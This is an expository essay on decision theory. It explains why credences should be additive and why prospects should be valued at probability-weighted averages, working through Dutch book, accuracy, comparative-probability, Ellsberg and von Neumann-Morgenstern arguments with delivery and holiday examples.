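# Probabilistic coherence and additive utility as requirements on an agent's preferences

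## What does it mean for probabilities and values to add up over disjoint outcomes?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, wants and choices should fit together when the agent does not know what will happen. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. On the standard theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the act's possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain, and the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5,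 so the walker should take the umbrella.

That sum depends on two coherence requirements. The walker's probabilities for "rain" and "no rain" must add up to one, and the value of facing "one or the other" must be the probability-weighted average of the values of the two. These requirements concern how an agent's judgements fit together, and they leave almost entirely open what the agent believes or wants.

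### Events and probabilities

An event is something that may or may not be true, such as "the parcel arrives late". Some writers treat an event as a set of possible outcomes and others as a proposition, but the mathematics is the same either way (*Interpretations of Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). Two events are disjoint when they cannot both happen. "Early" and "by road" are not disjoint, because a parcel can be both. A partition is a set of disjoint events, one of which must happen. For a parcel that is sure to come, "early", "on time" and "late" form a partition.

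A probability P gives each event a number. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the usual axioms in 1933:

- P(A) is never negative.
- An event that is certain to happen has probability 1.
- If A and B are disjoint, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The probabilities of the members of any finite partition therefore add up to one, since it is certain that one of them will happen. The agent divides this total, called the probability mass, among the members.

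The additivity axiom applies only to disjoint events because adding the probabilities of overlapping events counts their shared outcomes twice. For example, a fair die has probability 1/2 of landing on an odd number and probability 1/2 of landing on a number less than four. Adding these would make "odd or less than four" certain, but the die can land on 4 or 6. The sum counts the shared outcomes, 1 and 3, twice. Subtracting their probability, 2/6, gives the right answer, 4/6.

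Setting the total at one is mostly a convention, since percentages work just as well with a total of 100, but additivity is a substantive requirement. Mass, length and area also add over parts that do not overlap, and any of them satisfies the same axioms once rescaled so that the whole comes to one. P is a probability because of how it is used, which here is to measure how confident an agent is. The axioms do not settle how confident the agent should be. Someone who gives "late" a probability of 0.3 and someone who gives it 0.9 can both be coherent.

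One more definition is needed. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that falls inside A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

For the die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

### Utility, and a delivery

Utility measures how much an agent wants something to be the case, all things considered. It doesn't have to correspond to pleasure or self-interest. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades; that outcome has the higher utility for her.

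Utilities carry more information than a ranking. Suppose the walker's utilities for "dry but carrying an umbrella", "wet" and "dry and unencumbered" change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, which leaves their order the same. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, more than the 4 for taking it, so the advice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it. The advice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on the choice of zero point or unit, which is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

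Now consider a customer who is waiting for a parcel.

| Event | Probability P | Utility U | Value measure V = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| On time | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole delivery | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The delivery's expected utility is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. But the customer can't work out how good it would be for the parcel not to be late by adding the utilities of "early" and "on time". That gives 16, and no way for the parcel to arrive is worth more than 10. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a picnic. If utilities added, someone who liked two parks equally would be twice as pleased to hear that the picnic will be in one of them as to hear which one.

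The midpoint, 8, is wrong as well, since it ignores the fact that "on time" is likelier than "early". If the parcel is not late, the probability that it is early is 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, and the probability that it is on time is 0.5/0.7, about 0.71. Averaging with those weights gives

U(early or on time) = (0.2/0.7) × 10 + (0.5/0.7) × 6 = 5/0.7 ≈ 7.14.

The utility, or desirability, of an event A, written U(A), is how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also called it "news value", a phrase that Schwarz repeats in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. News that the parcel will not be late raises the customer's expected utility from 5 to 7.14.

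For any disjoint A and B that are not both certain to fail, the general rule is

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This rule can be derived from the definition of conditional expectation if we start with utilities for fully specified outcomes, while the Jeffrey–Bolker theory takes averaging as basic. The division is needed in either case. Without it, "early or on time" would score 5, less than "on time" alone, and less probable events would have scores closer to zero. For example, an early delivery with probability 0.01 would score only 0.1.

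Two consequences follow in a couple of lines. Write V(A) for P(A)U(A), as in the last column of the table. Since A and B are disjoint, the denominator of the rule is just P(A or B). Multiplying both sides by it gives

P(A or B) U(A or B) = P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B),

which is to say V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B). So V adds. U, on the other hand, averages: the weights P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)] and P(B)/[P(A) + P(B)] are never negative and total one, so U(A or B) cannot lie above the better of the two or below the worse. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, prints the formulas for probability and utility one under the other, and the contrast is easy to see there.

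Probability behaves like volume, V like mass and U like density. When someone joins two blocks of different metals, the volumes and masses add, but the density of the result is an average.

V is useful for adding up value over outcomes, but an agent should not rank events by it. "Early" has a V of 2 and "on time" has a V of 3, although the customer would much prefer the parcel early. V also depends on where the zero point of utility is set. One convention gives any certain event a utility of 0. In the delivery example, this means subtracting 5 from every utility, so that the utilities become 5, 1 and −5 and the values of V become 1, 0.5 and −1.5. The new values of V still add, now to 0, so V(late) is the negative of V(not late). The utility of "early or on time" drops from 7.14 to 2.14, but its rank stays the same.

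### Why redescription must not matter

Any list of outcomes can be made more detailed. In Broome's example of a refreshing swim with friends, the swimmer may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the utility of the swim already averages over unlisted possibilities. The customer's utility of 6 for "on time" is also an average. Suppose an on-time parcel comes either by road or by air, and the customer slightly prefers road. A coherent split might give "on time by road" a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 7, and "on time by air" a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 4.5. The probabilities still add up to 0.5 and the values of V to 2.1 + 0.9 = 3, so the delivery is still worth 5.

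If the customer makes the split carelessly, giving each route a probability of 0.3 and a utility of 6, the total probability becomes 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, and the sum of the values becomes 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.6. The parcel has not moved and the customer has learned nothing, but the delivery's value has risen by 0.6 because one line of the list became two.

Rescaling the probabilities to total one does not fix this. It gives 5.6/1.1, or about 5.09, because "on time" has a larger share of the probability than it had before the split. The customer has to revise the probabilities of the two routes so that they add up to 0.5.

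The probabilities can also add up correctly while the values are wrong. For example, the routes might have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 but utilities 6 and 7. Their values of V then sum to 3.2, and the delivery comes out at 5.2. This violates the averaging rule. If the parts are worth 6 and 7, "on time" is worth 6.4, and if "on time" is worth 6, at least one of the parts is overrated. The arithmetic shows that these numbers conflict, but not which one the customer should give up.

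The test assumes that logically equivalent descriptions get the same probability and utility. "On time" and "on time by road or on time by air" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so an agent who values them differently is responding to the wording. Given that assumption, the averaging rule gives an event the same utility however finely one divides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the event that it rains, which one can divide coarsely, by whether one goes to the beach, or finely, by millimetres per hour. The utility of rain should be the same either way.

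This is an idealisation, since real people often fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. People can also easily confuse redescription with a change of mind. The mention of air freight might remind the customer that the courier has a fast option, so that "on time" really does deserve a probability of 0.6. The other probabilities must then fall by a total of 0.1. If only "late" falls, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the delivery is worth 2 + 3.6 + 0 = 5.6. The careless split gave the same figure, but now the customer has a reason for it, because a late parcel seems less likely than before.

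### Three things that "additive" can mean

Writers use "additive" for different claims that are easy to confuse. Probability adds over disjoint events, so P(early or on time) = P(early) + P(on time) = 0.7. The value measure also adds over disjoint events, so V(early or on time) = V(early) + V(on time) = 5. In both sums, the terms belong to alternatives, only one of which can come true. But when economists and moral philosophers speak of additive utility, they often mean that the utility of several things that can all be real *together* is a sum of separate scores, one for each good, moment or person.

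Neither coherence requirement implies additivity of this last kind. Suppose a customer has ordered a tent and its poles in separate parcels. Having both is worth 10, having only the tent is worth 1, and having only the poles or neither is worth 0. If utility were a score for the tent parcel plus a score for the poles parcel, the utilities of "both" and "neither" would have the same sum as those of "tent only" and "poles only", but the sums are 10 and 1. The customer is still coherent. If each of the four cases has a probability of 0.25, the values of V are 2.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.75 as required.

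Additivity across goods requires a condition called separability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it with flats that differ in size, location and rent. A tenant might prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach when both cost £500 a month, but have the opposite preference when both cost £400. The tenant's ranking of size and location then depends on the rent. Strong separability rules this out by requiring that the ranking of options that differ in some respects not depend on the respects in which they agree. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over at least three attributes can be represented by a sum of scores if and only if they are strongly separable (with a technical condition when there are uncountably many combinations). Necessity is easier to see because, as Weirich (2015) observes in *Separability*, if a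 bundle's utility is the sum of its parts' utilities, then improving one part while holding the rest fixed always improves the bundle.

Sums of this kind also go wrong when the items overlap. In the same textbook, a small central flat scores −2 and a larger suburban one 0 when the list of pros and cons has one line each for location, size and cost. Adding lines for "short commute" and "can get up later" raises the central flat to 0 and lowers the suburban one to −2, but these lines only count the advantage of location again. With probabilities, a total above one would have exposed the mistake, but a list of pros and cons has no fixed total to check against.

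Additivity over time is also a further assumption. Someone who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not one every day, cannot score each day separately and add up the scores. A defender can reply that the list of what the drinker values left something out, such as variety, and that the sum works once it is included. That may well be right, but it means that an apparent counterexample may show only that the list is incomplete, which makes separability hard to refute with examples.

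Adding utilities across people requires the most assumptions. Each person's utility scale has its own zero and unit, so preferences alone do not show whether 10 for one person matches 10 for another. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that social utility is a sum of individual utilities if everyone's preferences obey expected utility theory, the social ranking obeys it too, and that ranking meets the Pareto condition. Under this condition, two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and one is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Broome found that the proof requires very stringent assumptions in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. Many people also reject the conclusion, because it implies that utilities of 10 for each of four people are no better than 20, 0, 20 and 0. Someone who thinks the equal distribution is better can keep both coherence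 requirements, for each person and for the social ranking, and give up the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects.

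## Why should degrees of belief be additive and total one?

The careless split of the delivery gave four probabilities that total 1.1. Calling them "probabilities" assumes that they should total one, so we need a more neutral word. Philosophers call a person's confidence in an event a degree of belief, or credence, and measure it from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the claim that credences should obey Kolmogorov's axioms. The two best-known arguments for it are that non-additive credences can lead to sure losses of money and that they are less accurate than they could be.

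### Bets that lose whatever happens

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the betting argument in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. In this argument, the price a person considers fair for a bet measures their credence. If a bet pays $1 when the parcel is early and nothing otherwise, a customer with a credence of 0.40 in "early" should regard $0.40 as a fair price and so be willing to either buy or sell the bet at that price.

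Suppose the customer has credences of 0.40 in "early", 0.40 in "on time" and 0.70 in "early or on time". Additivity requires the last to be 0.80. A bettor who knows these credences, but no more about the parcel than the customer does, sells the customer the bets on "early" and "on time" for a total of $0.80 and buys the bet on "early or on time" from the customer for $0.70.

| What happens | Net price | Customer collects | Customer pays out | Result |
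|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.10 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| On time | −0.10 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Late | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

This is a Dutch book, which Hajek defines as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. If the customer errs in the other direction, with credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, the bettor reverses the trades. The customer sells the first two bets for a total of $0.60, buys the third for $0.70, and again loses $0.10 in every case.

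A total other than one also leads to a certain loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, and so pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The customer with the careless split would pay $1.10 for four bets that together return $1. If the total is too low, say 0.90, the customer sells all the bets for $0.90 and has to pay out $1.

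Conversely, if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices can lose in every case. Someone who buys a $1 bet on A for P(A) gains 1 − P(A) with probability P(A) and loses P(A) with probability 1 − P(A), so the expected gain is zero for both buyer and seller. Expected gains add, so any finite collection of these trades also has an expected gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain, so there can't be one. (Infinitely many outcomes raise separate problems.) Without this result, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent, since coherent people might face it too.

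The argument is weak as a warning about money. The customer can refuse to bet, and hardly anyone meets a bettor who knows all their credences. A bettor could also reverse every trade and give the customer a sure gain of $0.10. Ramsey mentioned the book only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this has led to considerable debate about what he meant to show.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the loss as a dramatic illustration of a fault in the credences. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone with such credences would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. The bets on "early" and "on time" together pay $1 in exactly the cases where the bet on "early or on time" does, but the customer values this prospect at $0.80 under one description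 and $0.70 under the other. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The kinder bettor's gift is as much evidence of it as the loss is.

### The package objection

This diagnosis relies on more than consistency. The argument needs both of these equalities:

price of "early" + price of "on time" = price of the two bets together = price of "early or on time".

Consistency supports the equality on the right, because the two bets together are the same prospect as the single bet. The equality on the left is a claim about how values combine. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists it as a premise, the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, the agent ought to pay X + Y for both.

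The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent can reject this premise without inconsistency. The customer may value each bet at $0.40 on its own, the two together at $0.70, and the bet on "early or on time" at $0.70. Offered the whole book, the customer declines, because it charges $0.80 for two bets that the customer values at $0.70 together. The customer assigns no prospect two prices and can't be led into a sure loss, yet the credences are still not additive. On this view, the argument establishes that credences are additive only by assuming that the values of bets are.

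Goods often fail to add in this way. In Armendt's example, a traveller with $2 can take the bus home for $1 but would prefer a cab, which costs $6. The traveller would bet $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would accept the same bet on a five, but won't take both bets because losing both would mean walking home.

Armendt replies that the dollar amounts in this example leave out the walk, which also matters to the traveller. If the stakes were in units of value instead of money, the prices would reflect the walk too. Very small monetary stakes have nearly the same effect, since a one-cent bet doesn't put the bus fare at risk.

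A critic could insist that even in units of value, two losses together are worse than the sum of the two. Armendt answers that this objection would also apply to a package of two $1 bets on the *same* event. If combined losses count extra, the critic won't pay twice as much for a $2 bet on "early" as for a $1 bet. No single number then measures the critic's credence in "early", because the number changes with the stake. But a sailor's confidence that a storm is coming shouldn't depend on whether the sailor stands to lose a boat or merely has to carry an umbrella. So a critic who rejects additivity on these grounds is rejecting the idea of a degree of belief that stays fixed while the stakes change.

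I find no comparable answer in this line of reply when the package is worth *more* than its parts.

Armendt concedes the gap, since someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrower policies that together cover the same risks. Fear of combined losses can't explain that preference, so the point about stakes doesn't apply to it. Armendt replies that such cases would spoil the illustration only if they were pervasive, and that plausible examples are hard to find. But Ellsberg's urn, discussed below, provides an example in which many people endorse such preferences on reflection.

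A more ambitious defence uses theorems that derive the additivity of bets' values from axioms about preference. But the critic can then question the axioms. Jeffrey said of one axiom of his theory, "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted by Armendt).

### Accuracy instead of money

The accuracy argument starts from a way of scoring credences against the facts, without using bets. The usual choice is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Each event has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the score is the sum, over all the events, of the squared difference between this value and the credence. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

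The table compares the scores of the customer's credences with those of an additive set. The customer's credences are 0.40 for "early", 0.40 for "on time" and 0.70 for "early or on time", and the additive ones are about 0.367, 0.367 and 0.733.

| What happens | Penalty for the customer | Penalty for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.610 | 0.607 |
| On time | 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.610 | 0.607 |
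| Late | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.810 | 0.807 |

The rival does better whatever happens. The margin is small because the customer's credences miss additivity by only 0.1.

The rival can be found geometrically by treating the three credences as the coordinates of a point in space. The possible patterns of truth are then the points (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the coherent credences make up the triangle with these corners. The customer's point lies off the triangle, and the rival is the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the customer's point to any corner equals the squared distance from the rival to that corner plus the squared distance between the two points, which is 1/300. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the corner representing the actual pattern of truth, so the rival's penalty is 1/300 lower in every case.

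Any incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every case, and no rival to a coherent set does at least as well in every case. De Finetti established this for the Brier score, and the philosopher James Joyce turned the approach into an argument for probabilism in 1998. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved the result for a much wider class of scores in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). As with Dutch books, the argument needs the claim about coherent sets, because without it coherent people might be open to the same criticism.

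The scores in this class are continuous and strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if someone with a credence of p in an event always expects a lower penalty from announcing p than from announcing any other number. For example, Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster whose credence is 0.6. The Brier score squares the gap between the announced number and the truth value, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this score, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 from announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 from announcing 0.65. If the gap is not squared, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster expects a lower penalty from announcing 0.65.

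The accuracy argument depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and compare a credence of 1/3 in each with a credence of 0 in each. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false), the credences of 1/3 have a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 and the credences of 0 have a penalty of 1. The incoherent credences of 0 therefore score better whichever outcome happens, so someone who uses the accuracy argument has to explain why accuracy should be measured by a strictly proper score.

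One explanation is that a person who knows a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads can reasonably have a credence of 0.6 in heads, and a good measure of accuracy shouldn't make that person expect to do better with 0.65. This seems right for known chances. But the calculation of expected accuracy weights an event by the person's credence p and its negation by 1 − p, so the rule is designed for people whose credences in the two total one. A critic of additivity can ask why the measure should be chosen to suit those people in particular.

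The penalty is also assumed to be a sum over events, which may look like the Package Principle in another form, but the theorem can be proved without this assumption. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) recounts how Pettigrew announced such a version. His proof had flaws, but Nielsen and Pruss found correct proofs, which still assume that the penalty is continuous.

Another limit is that the theorem gives a reason to think the customer's original credences are defective, but doesn't show how to repair them. Suppose the customer knows that the chances of "early" and "on time" are 0.40 each. The right correction is to raise the credence in "early or on time" to 0.80. That lowers the penalty to 0.56 if the parcel is early or on time, but raises it from 0.81 to 0.96 if the parcel is late. So the credences that fit the evidence aren't the ones that have a lower penalty than the customer's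 in every case.

### Comparisons without numbers

Both arguments assume that credences are numbers. People more often judge only that one event is more likely than another, and de Finetti hoped to derive additivity from such comparisons. Under his central axiom, if an event C is disjoint from both A and B, then A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". For instance, someone who thinks "early" is more likely than "late" must also think "early or on time" is more likely than "late or on time".

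Any ranking that comes from a probability satisfies this axiom, because adding P(C) to both sides of an inequality preserves it. De Finetti conjectured that, when there are finitely many outcomes, a ranking comes from a probability if it is complete and transitive, obeys the axiom, and places every uncertain event between the impossible and the certain.

In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives the comparisons that cause the trouble:

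- "a or c or d" is likelier than "b or e".
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d".
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d".
- d is likelier than "a or c".

If a probability matched these comparisons, the probabilities on the left would add up to more than those on the right. But both sides contain a, c and d twice and b and e once, so their sums are equal.

Building such a ranking shows how it can satisfy the axiom. If a, b, c, d and e have weights of 0.9, 2, 2.9, 3.9 and 6, a ranking of events by total weight obeys de Finetti's axiom, because dividing by 15.7 turns the weights into probabilities. This ranking also contains the last three comparisons on the list, with weights of 6.9 against 6.8, 4.9 against 4.8, and 3.9 against 3.8. It reverses the remaining comparison, since "b or e" weighs 8 and "a or c or d" weighs 7.7.

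We can swap those two events and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. No other event weighs between 7.7 and 8, so the two are adjacent in the ranking and it stays transitive. The axiom also still holds, because the two events have no shared outcome to remove and together contain all five outcomes, which leaves none to add to both. The new ranking meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no assignment of probabilities matches it.

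The logician Dana Scott published a stronger axiom in 1964. It applies to two equally long lists of events when, whatever happens, the same number of events on each list are true. The axiom forbids an agent to think each event on one list at least as likely as its partner on the other, and some event strictly likelier. Konek explains in *Comparative Probabilities* that this axiom and some undemanding conditions are necessary and sufficient for a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes to match a probability.

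The theorem also extends to people who have no opinion about some comparisons. Konek's example is someone who can't say whether copper passing one price by 2025 is likelier than nickel passing another. If the comparisons this person does make satisfy Scott's axiom, at least one probability function is consistent with all of them. Satisfying the axiom is a weaker requirement than having a precise credence in everything.

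Scott's axiom is less obvious than de Finetti's, and Snow observes that Scott gave no reason why a rational person should count events in this way. Snow suggests a reason based on a task in which someone picks one event from each of several pairs, trying to have as many of the chosen events as possible turn out true. A person with the ranking above picks the event they consider more likely in each of the four comparisons and expects to do better than with the rejected events. But exactly as many of the rejected events will be true, so if each true event pays $1, the two sets of bets pay the same amount whatever happens.

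This is weaker than a sure loss. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, notes more generally that a ranking of events can be free of arbitrage (riskless profit) and still have no additive representation. Schick's objection also applies, since someone might prefer each of the four bets on its own but be indifferent between the two packages.

Snow has another argument that avoids packages. When people compare compound events, they trade off advantages. If "a or e" is likelier than "c or d", then a must exceed the lead of "c or d" over e. That lead is larger than the lead of b over a (by the first comparison on the list), which is larger than the lead of d over c (by the third), which is larger than a (by the last). So a would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. The argument assumes that a person can rank such leads transitively. That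 is more than de Finetti's axiom requires, but it does describe how people seem to reason about likelihood.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

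Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. In each case they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. If a preference for a bet shows which event the person thinks likelier, these choices violate de Finetti's axiom, because they rank red above black but reverse the order when yellow is added to both. No additive credences can fit this ranking, since P(red) > P(black) implies P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow).

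Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people neither conform to the standard axioms in such situations nor wish to, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". The strength of this tendency is an empirical question. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the point at which people are indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, and found aversion to the unknown odds only as a secondary phenomenon. But the challenge to additivity requires only that someone can choose this way after careful thought without making a mistake, however rare the pattern is.

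A non-additive measure fits the choices:

| Event | Measure |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 1/6 |
| Red or black | 1/2 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Any colour | 1 |

Red has a higher measure than black, and "black or yellow" has a higher measure than "red or yellow". The certain event still gets 1, and the measures of "red" and "not red" still add up to 1. But the measures of the three colours total only 2/3, because "black or yellow" gets 1/3 more than "black" and "yellow" combined. Armendt's reply about stakes could not handle this kind of case. The numbers can be read as the lowest probabilities that a cautious person takes seriously, given a hunch that there are at least 15 black balls and at least 15 yellow ones.

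The table is also an example of a belief function, which the statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A total mass of one is spread over *sets* of outcomes, so evidence can support "black or yellow" without supporting either colour. Here red gets a mass of 1/3, black 1/6, yellow 1/6, and the undivided set "black or yellow" the remaining 1/3. The belief in an event is the sum of the masses lying wholly inside it. The beliefs therefore don't add, even though the masses total one. A defender of additivity can accept this as a description of the evidence and still hold that anyone who has to choose between black and yellow must divide the undivided third somehow.

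Such a measure can't be put directly into the expected utility formula. Suppose a bet has a utility of 10 on black, 10 on yellow and 0 on red. If black and yellow count as separate outcomes, the bet is worth 10/6 + 10/6, or about 3.33. If "black or yellow" counts as one outcome, it is worth 20/3, or about 6.67. The bet's value therefore depends on how its outcomes are described, which Ramsey called absurd.

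The economist David Schmeidler solved this problem in 1989 with Choquet expected utility, a theory named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. It orders the outcomes from best to worst and gives each one a weight equal to what it adds to the measure of the outcomes above it. Suppose a bet has a utility of 10 on black, 6 on yellow and 0 on red. Black gets a weight of 1/6. "Black or yellow" has a measure of 2/3, so yellow gets 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, and red gets the remaining 1/3. The bet is worth 10/6 + 6/2 + 0, or about 4.67.

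The weights in any one bet total one, and splitting an outcome into equally good parts no longer changes the value. With 10 on both black and yellow, the bet is worth 10/6 + 10/2, about 6.67, as it should be. However, a colour's weight now depends on its rank. If yellow paid more than black, yellow would get 1/6 and black 1/2.

Someone who follows this rule is also safe from Dutch books. Suppose the stakes are small enough for dollars to measure utility. The person will pay at most 1/6 of a dollar for a $1 bet on black. If they sell that bet, they lose $1 when the ball is black, so black becomes the worst outcome and gets a weight of 1/2. They therefore won't sell for less than half a dollar. Hajek first assumes a single price for buying and selling, which doesn't hold here, and later relaxes that assumption. An outsider who gave each colour a probability of 1/3 would see an expected gain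 of zero or more in every trade that this person accepts. By the reasoning behind the converse theorem, no set of those trades can lose in every case. The Dutch book argument therefore works against non-additive credences only if they fix one price for both sides of a bet.

Defenders of additivity can reply that the person cares about something besides the $100. Perhaps losing feels worse when the urn may have been stacked against them. If the outcomes include that feeling, the choices fit additive credences. This may be true of many people, but the reply has the same weakness as the defence of separability, because almost any choice becomes coherent with enough freedom to redescribe the outcomes.

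The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a more pointed reply in 1961. He compared two plans that each use a fair coin toss to select a bet. Under the first, heads gives the bet on red and tails the bet on "black or yellow". Under the second, heads gives the bet on black and tails the bet on "red or yellow". Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the Ellsberg chooser prefers the first plan's bet. Yet for each colour of ball, both plans win on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a one-half chance of $100 whatever the urn contains.

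Schmeidler's theory handles this by calculating the chance of winning for each colour before applying the non-additive measure, so both plans have the same value. But the chooser has to accept that replacing the bet on each side of a coin with a better one can leave the whole gamble no better. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to keep credences additive, based on a principle about the value of gambles rather than on sure losses or accuracy.

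## Why should an uncertain prospect be worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes?

Additive credences are not enough to show that a prospect is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. A customer could give "early", "on time" and "late" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and still rank couriers by their worst possible result, or by their most likely one. An argument for averaging also needs something like the principle Raiffa used in his reply to Ellsberg, that a gamble on a coin flip improves when you replace the bet on each side of the coin with a better one.

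One defence of averaging appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the average gain per trial will very probably be close to the expected gain. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and no finite number of trials makes this result certain. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adds that the defence assumes what it is meant to prove. A thousand coin tosses for 3 units or nothing will probably bring in about 1,500 units but could bring in nothing, while a thousand sure gains of 1 unit bring in exactly 1,000. Anyone who prefers the tosses already has a way of weighing probabilities against amounts.

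### From four axioms to an average

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a different argument in 1944. They considered lotteries, meaning prospects with known probabilities, and assumed four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
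- **Continuity:** if M ranks between L and N, there is some probability p at which "L with probability p, otherwise N" is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** L is at least as good as M if and only if "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every N and every p above zero.

Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness. The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump, a sequence of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff will swap a trip to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay a fee to get the Amsterdam trip back.

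The holiday example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also shows how the axioms lead to a probability-weighted average. Suppose a traveller has transitive preferences and likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least.

1. *A higher chance of Cardiff is better.* Compare a 0.6 chance of Cardiff with a 0.5 chance, with Amsterdam otherwise. Both lotteries give Cardiff with probability 0.5 and Amsterdam with probability 0.4. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which is a chance of Cardiff in one and of Amsterdam in the other. By independence, the traveller prefers the 0.6 chance.
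2. *Every holiday matches some chance of Cardiff.* This is continuity. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 0.75 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. No other chance will do, since a higher one would be better and a lower one worse. We can therefore use this number as Bangkok's utility, with 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff.
3. *Substitute.* Consider a lottery that gives Amsterdam with probability 0.4, Bangkok with probability 0.4 and Cardiff with probability 0.2. By independence, the traveller doesn't mind if the organiser replaces Bangkok with the lottery that matches it, because everything else stays the same.
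4. *Add up the chances of Cardiff.* The traveller can now reach Cardiff directly, with probability 0.2, or through the replacement lottery, with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. These routes are disjoint, so the total is 0.5.

The original lottery is therefore exactly as good as an even chance of Cardiff. Its expected utility is the same number, 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The same substitution turns any lottery over outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, into a chance of the best outcome equal to

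p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

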